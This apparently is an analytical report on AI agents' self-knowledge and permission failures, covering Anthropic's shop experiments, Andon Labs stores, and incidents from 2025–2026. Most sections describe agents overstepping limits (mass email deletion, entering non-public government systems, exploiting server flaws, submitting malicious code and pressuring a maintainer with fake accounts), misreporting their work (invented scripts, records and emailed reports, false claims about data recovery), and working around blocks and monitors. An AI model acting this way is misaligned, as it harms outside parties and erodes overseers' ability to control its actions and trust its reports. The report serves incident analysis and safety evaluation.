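On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius reported discussing restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

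Then Claudius noticed it was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its notes that security staff had told it in a meeting that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. The meeting never happened, but this invented explanation led Claudius back to the correct belief that it was not human. It told the employees the story and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set this off. It had told Claudius some things that were untrue, including that its messages went by email when they went through Slack. But the instructions were right on the point Claudius got wrong. Claudius presumably still had the general knowledge that software has no body. In Kokotajlo's terms, the more likely failure was in self-location, because Claudius stopped applying that knowledge to itself.

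The episode seems to have cost the business little or nothing. Anthropic mentions no loss from it, and attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then sold for less than it had paid. This was partly luck, because Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and people restocked the shelves whatever Claudius believed about its own body. A delivery business could have lost customers that morning.

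### Wrong about itself, or just a bad shopkeeper

Most of the expensive mistakes in the first phase were errors of judgment. Claudius didn't need to know anything about itself to see that $100 was a good price for a $15 product. But it made an error about its own business when, for a while, it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The losses on cubes are a mixed case, because Claudius failed to research prices but its tools also didn't always show what it had paid.

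Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines with more than 500 customers. The agents, which ran on six models, made no meaningful profit. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own later calculation, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. After a customer questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. These customers enjoyed tricking the agents, often several times a day, so the losses don't show how an ordinary shop would do.

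Other cases look like mistaken self-knowledge but may not be. An agent running on GPT-5 described a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When asked about it repeatedly, the agent gave the script's name and inputs and never admitted that no such script existed. Its messages do not show whether the model believed the script was real.

An Andon Labs founder asked an agent running on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the names of the people on the shop's pricing team, a team the agent had made up. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no names, then invented four. Another time it reasoned that it could not send email, then told the same founder that it had emailed him a safety report. More self-knowledge would not have helped, because the agent already knew its limits well enough and misstated them anyway.

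### Better tools and a bad chief executive

Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a constant display of what it had paid for each item, a web browser and a tool for setting itself reminders. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

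Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes. They work without Claudius judging its own abilities any better, because an agent that looks up every price doesn't need to know that its guesses are bad. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash ran on the same model and had the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

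Claudius still made mistakes about its authority. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no power to hire anyone, and when told so, it replied that the offer would need the chief executive's approval anyway. It also confused a vote on the manager agent's name with an election, and announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

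Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Months in charge of a real store

Andon Labs later opened a public shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to spend. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

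Luna wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in.

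The policy was still in Luna's memory when it finally looked. A larger store of notes would not have fixed this, because Luna lacked a reason to open it. Meiklejohn (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Memory Isn't Learning* about Claude as a programming assistant. Claude saved a lesson to a file after each failure and reread its files at the start of every conversation, yet one bug still occurred five times, even with the note in view.

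Agents also continued to make mistakes about the resources available to them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café opened by Andon Labs, where the agent in charge ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode.

Luna, unlike Claudius, remembered that it was an AI. It left this out of its job advertisements, explaining that it would confuse candidates and put off good ones, and did not always mention it in interviews unless asked. Knowing it was an AI helped Luna decide what to conceal, but the shop was still not profitable by August 2026. The comparison with Claudius is loose, since the two agents ran different businesses on different models. Still, as far as anyone has reported, the day Claudius thought it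 was human did less damage than Luna's months without its own attendance policy.

### When agents stop to ask

An agent that stops to ask a question has recognised that it lacks something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figures on how often this happens. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. The study also sorted the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts.)

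| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the problem |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user's meaning |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | The means to continue |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

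Requests for access and approval make up 23% of the stops, and these depend most clearly on what the agent knows about itself. It has to recognise that it has no password for a system, or that an action it could take needs someone's consent. Nearly half the stops concern what the user wants. Expecting to fail is not among the common reasons Claude stopped, though such doubts may have prompted some of the choices it offered.

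Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but Claude may be responding to the task rather than to an estimate of its own skill, since a complicated request usually leaves more for the user to decide. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. Its figures don't include the times when Claude should have asked but carried on, and those matter most to a firm with live customer records.

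How often an agent asks questions also depends on how its developer trains and instructs it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's Codex instructions tell the model to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked". Two agents with the same self-knowledge would ask at very different rates under these policies.

Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, but they also let Claude work without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20%. They seem to have stopped checking each action beforehand and started watching for trouble.

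That works only while somebody is watching. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. During a three-day migration, the agent may find overnight that the next step needs approval. It can work on other tables until staff return if it knows which ones it may change without asking.

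## Incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions

Suppose the migration agent deletes the old customer records, and the firm complains that it exceeded its permissions. Several failures could explain this. The firm may have given the agent's database account delete rights that the job didn't require, or never decided whether the agent was allowed to delete anything. The agent may have read the rule on the first day and lost it when its context window filled. Or it may have known that deletion was forbidden and deleted the records anyway.

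To tell these apart, an investigator has to establish what the agent could technically do, what its owner had authorised, what the agent believed its owner had authorised, and whether it acted on that belief. Telling the agent more about its permissions would have saved the records only if it was wrong about what its owner had authorised and would have stayed within those limits had it known them.

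### A lost instruction and a misread setting

A researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. According to *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), the agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A harness that copied every standing restriction into each new context window would probably have prevented the first deletions. The researcher also sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she shut it down. This is harder to interpret, because the commands may not have reached the model while it was working.

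The cause of the best-known database deletion of 2025 is less clear. An investor named Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had written his key constraints in capital letters. Huang, who relies on reporting by Fortune, writes that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, made up four thousand user records, and falsely told Lemkin that it could not recover the data. The agent's access went well beyond its authority, but it may have either lost track of the constraints or knowingly disregarded them. Huang interprets the invented records as a cover-up. If so, the agent knew by then that something had gone wrong, but it may not have known before the deletion.

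In a September 2026 incident, the user was mistaken about the agent's permissions. Meta's personal agent, Muse, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint reports that Robb had chosen "Always" when setting Muse's permissions, but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. Muse appears to have been right about what its settings allowed, so even perfect knowledge of them would not have prevented the sale. Muse would have had to ask Robb despite having permission, which seems reasonable the first time an agent gives out someone's address.

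### Restrictions that agents treated as obstacles

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. According to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, the agent had run into blocks while looking for information, and it also got into three other government systems. Mint reports that OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the statistics and then acted without permission. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it.

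The agent was not authorised to enter these systems but turned out to be technically able to. These accounts do not show whether it mistook the blocks for website faults or recognised them as refusals and continued anyway.

Anthropic's review of October 9, 2026 describes many smaller cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company calls most of the behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server and finished its calculations there. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 twice reached public data that normally costs money. In these cases the models went beyond what the sites' owners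 had authorised, either because they misjudged what was authorised or because they did not care.

Two other cases in the review were closer to accidents. An evaluator had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Both models seem to have been wrong about which page they were on, much as the migration agent might be wrong about which database is open. Haiku already had the right instruction, so repeating it would not have helped.

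In the case that drew the most attention, Haiku 4.5 broke no rule. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, sharing personal information and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police site flagged the tip as spam.

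Nobody had decided what this agent was allowed to do, and it apparently treated whatever its instructions didn't forbid as permitted. Huang describes a similar gap in permissions at Amazon, where engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding. The tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

### A test incident and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. At the time of its July 2026 incident, it deliberately tested them under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In the tests that led to the incident, a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Live Science reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs,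 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so only one was among the other models' 79 runs. Anthropic also reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Some tasks were misconfigured, which made them hard or impossible to complete as intended. AISI had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI's explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

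During that run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the incident resulted from a mistake about its own situation, and correct information would probably have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it compacted into a summary, as happens in most long jobs. Each edit they then made to the summary added information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated fake results for its commands. Separately,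 the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate did not change. Even with 16 edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. It had the relevant facts in its context and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, which suggests that a lack of knowledge did not cause the attacks.

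Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

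An explicit prohibition helped but didn't prevent every attack. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). The section probably gave the model little information it couldn't already work out, since the model could state when asked that the attack was out of scope. More likely, the section was too direct to overlook. The model may also have given less weight to a conclusion it had to draw for itself than to an order. The migration firm would do better to write "do not delete the old records" than to explain why the records matter and leave the rest to the agent, but it shouldn't rely on that sentence alone, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite the prohibition.

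Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real harm. In the rest, the model may not have made a judgment until the researchers asked for one, which would help explain the gap.

Mythos 5 also reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might equally well have written. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they lacked the information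 about training to check.

These findings call for caution, partly because the researchers had to rely heavily on the models' written explanations, which may not match how the models reached their decisions. The replays were also simulations, so any model that suspected it was in a simulation was correct. And firms normally put rules about scope in the main instructions, where a model may give them more weight than it would in a summary of its own work.

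### Two models, two different failures

Anthropic has had similar incidents, and the agent's belief did matter in one of them. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed several security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

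Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and that the attack was therefore authorised, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

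In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it did not meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Several times it responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

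Opus 4.7 did not know what it was permitted to do, but mostly acted on that knowledge once it had it. Mythos 5 mostly failed to act on the knowledge it had. Both broke into outsiders' systems during a security exercise, so their actions alone would not reveal this difference. Investigators found it by changing what the model had read and running it again, which requires a full transcript and a safe imitation of the environment. Nobody has published a similar test for the Replit deletion or the Australian case.

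### How often agents stay within scope

AISI also built a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model works on a security exercise with a specified target, starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the main reason it gave when it did not try.

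| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

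GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might have carried it out. Opus 5.5's score isn't conclusive either, since the newer Claude models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but its attacks still broke the instructions.

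The rates also depend heavily on the test. In an Anthropic exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1% or less. An agent that can finish its job within the rules has less reason to break them, so a firm could reduce overstepping just by making sure the job is possible within the rules.

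Both tests mainly measure whether agents keep to a limit. To test whether agents know the limit, evaluators also have to ask them about it, as AISI did in its replay, and compare their answers with what they do.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the results of its internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain's description could fit either a model that misjudged its limits or one that ignored them.

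### Incidents without a denominator

Nobody knows how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work, because incident reports seldom include the number of jobs that went well. By May 2026, METR's database listed 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint. OpenAI has said its agents affected dozens of outside parties. Neither figure gives a rate. In October 2026, the US government began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, so the number of known incidents may rise even if agents don't exceed their permissions more often.

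Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of the most serious kind, which involved seven runs. A rate based on that total is probably too low for agents that could harm outsiders, because the first scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and in many of the others the model probably had no chance to do such harm. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is probably too high for ordinary use, because its tests removed safeguards and set some tasks that the agents could not finish as intended. Neither sample closely resembles a routine task such as a database migration.

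IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports a much higher figure from a survey of companies. Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders, and 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% (about 19% of the whole sample) reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or lost money. The survey was commissioned by Cequence, a security company that benefits if firms worry about their agents. The 65% is also a share of companies, so a firm whose agents overstepped once counts the same as one where it happens every day.

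### Enforcing limits outside the model

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to restrict access, for example by giving the agent a database account with no right to delete. This works only if somebody sets it up correctly. Anthropic's security exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but they had it. In the survey, 48.5% of organisations were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least access necessary for their work. Agents can also find gaps in restrictions, as several Claude models did when they got around a length limit that Anthropic had put on some of its web tools as a defence against malicious content.

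A firm can also use separate software to approve or block each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Meta uses a separate system, Sentinel, to regulate Muse's internet access. There would have been no obvious reason for Sentinel to stop the keyboard sale, because Robb's setting allowed it.

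Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. The cyberattack classifiers that it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An approver that relies on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop did. Three incidents are far too few to establish an error rate, and a firm would also want to know how often these classifiers block legitimate work.

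Suppose an approver catches 90% of forbidden actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Over the 600 steps of the migration, it would wrongly interrupt the agent about six times. If the agent tries one forbidden action and gives up when refused, the action succeeds 10% of the time. If the agent instead tries 20 different ways, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, assuming that the approver's mistakes are independent. The approver therefore protects much better against an agent that accepts a refusal.

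Huang also points out that people authorise whole tasks while software checks single operations, so the checks can miss harm that results from a combination of permitted operations. The migration agent might have permission to overwrite old backups and to drop finished tables, and destroy the only good copy of a table by doing both. Huang cites a Google DeepMind proposal to specify the authority that each part of an agent's plan has, derived from the overall task. The firm could then allow the agent to drop a table only after somebody has confirmed that a good backup exists.

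### Whether a restricted agent still needs to know its limits

In the theorems on memory, permissions matter only if the goal penalises overstepping, because the database otherwise responds the same way to authorised and unauthorised agents. If the database accepts deletions from one deployment and refuses them from another, permissions also affect which actions will succeed. An agent that takes its permissions into account when planning can then do a better job, even if its goal doesn't penalise overstepping.

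Knowing its permissions in advance helps an agent more when finding out by trying would do more harm. If a refused command wastes only a second, the agent can just try it. But suppose an agent plans to free disk space by deleting old tables on the second night of a job. If the command is refused at two in the morning, the job stops until someone comes to work. An agent that knew about the restriction could have asked for permission in the afternoon, or requested more disk space before it started. Only 34.2% of the organisations in the survey check authorisation when an agent acts, so in many firms the command might not be refused at all.

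Another drawback of finding limits by running into them is that the agent has to recognise a refusal. In several of these incidents, the agent met a block and looked for another way, which is sensible when a tool is broken but wrong when the action is prohibited. The harness can make the difference clearer by returning a message such as "you are not authorised to delete these tables; ask the database team" instead of a bare error code. The agent then learns about the limit when it needs to, and learns whom to ask for permission. Given the replay of Mythos 5's attack, it isn't safe to assume that every model will act on the message, so the block itself has to stay.

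Finally, a firm can enforce detailed limits only on systems it controls. It can restrict an agent's web access, but an agent that researches public spending needs to visit many sites, and no administrator can list in advance what every site's owner permits. The agent has to infer its limits on those sites from signs such as a login page or a refused request, and then keep to them.
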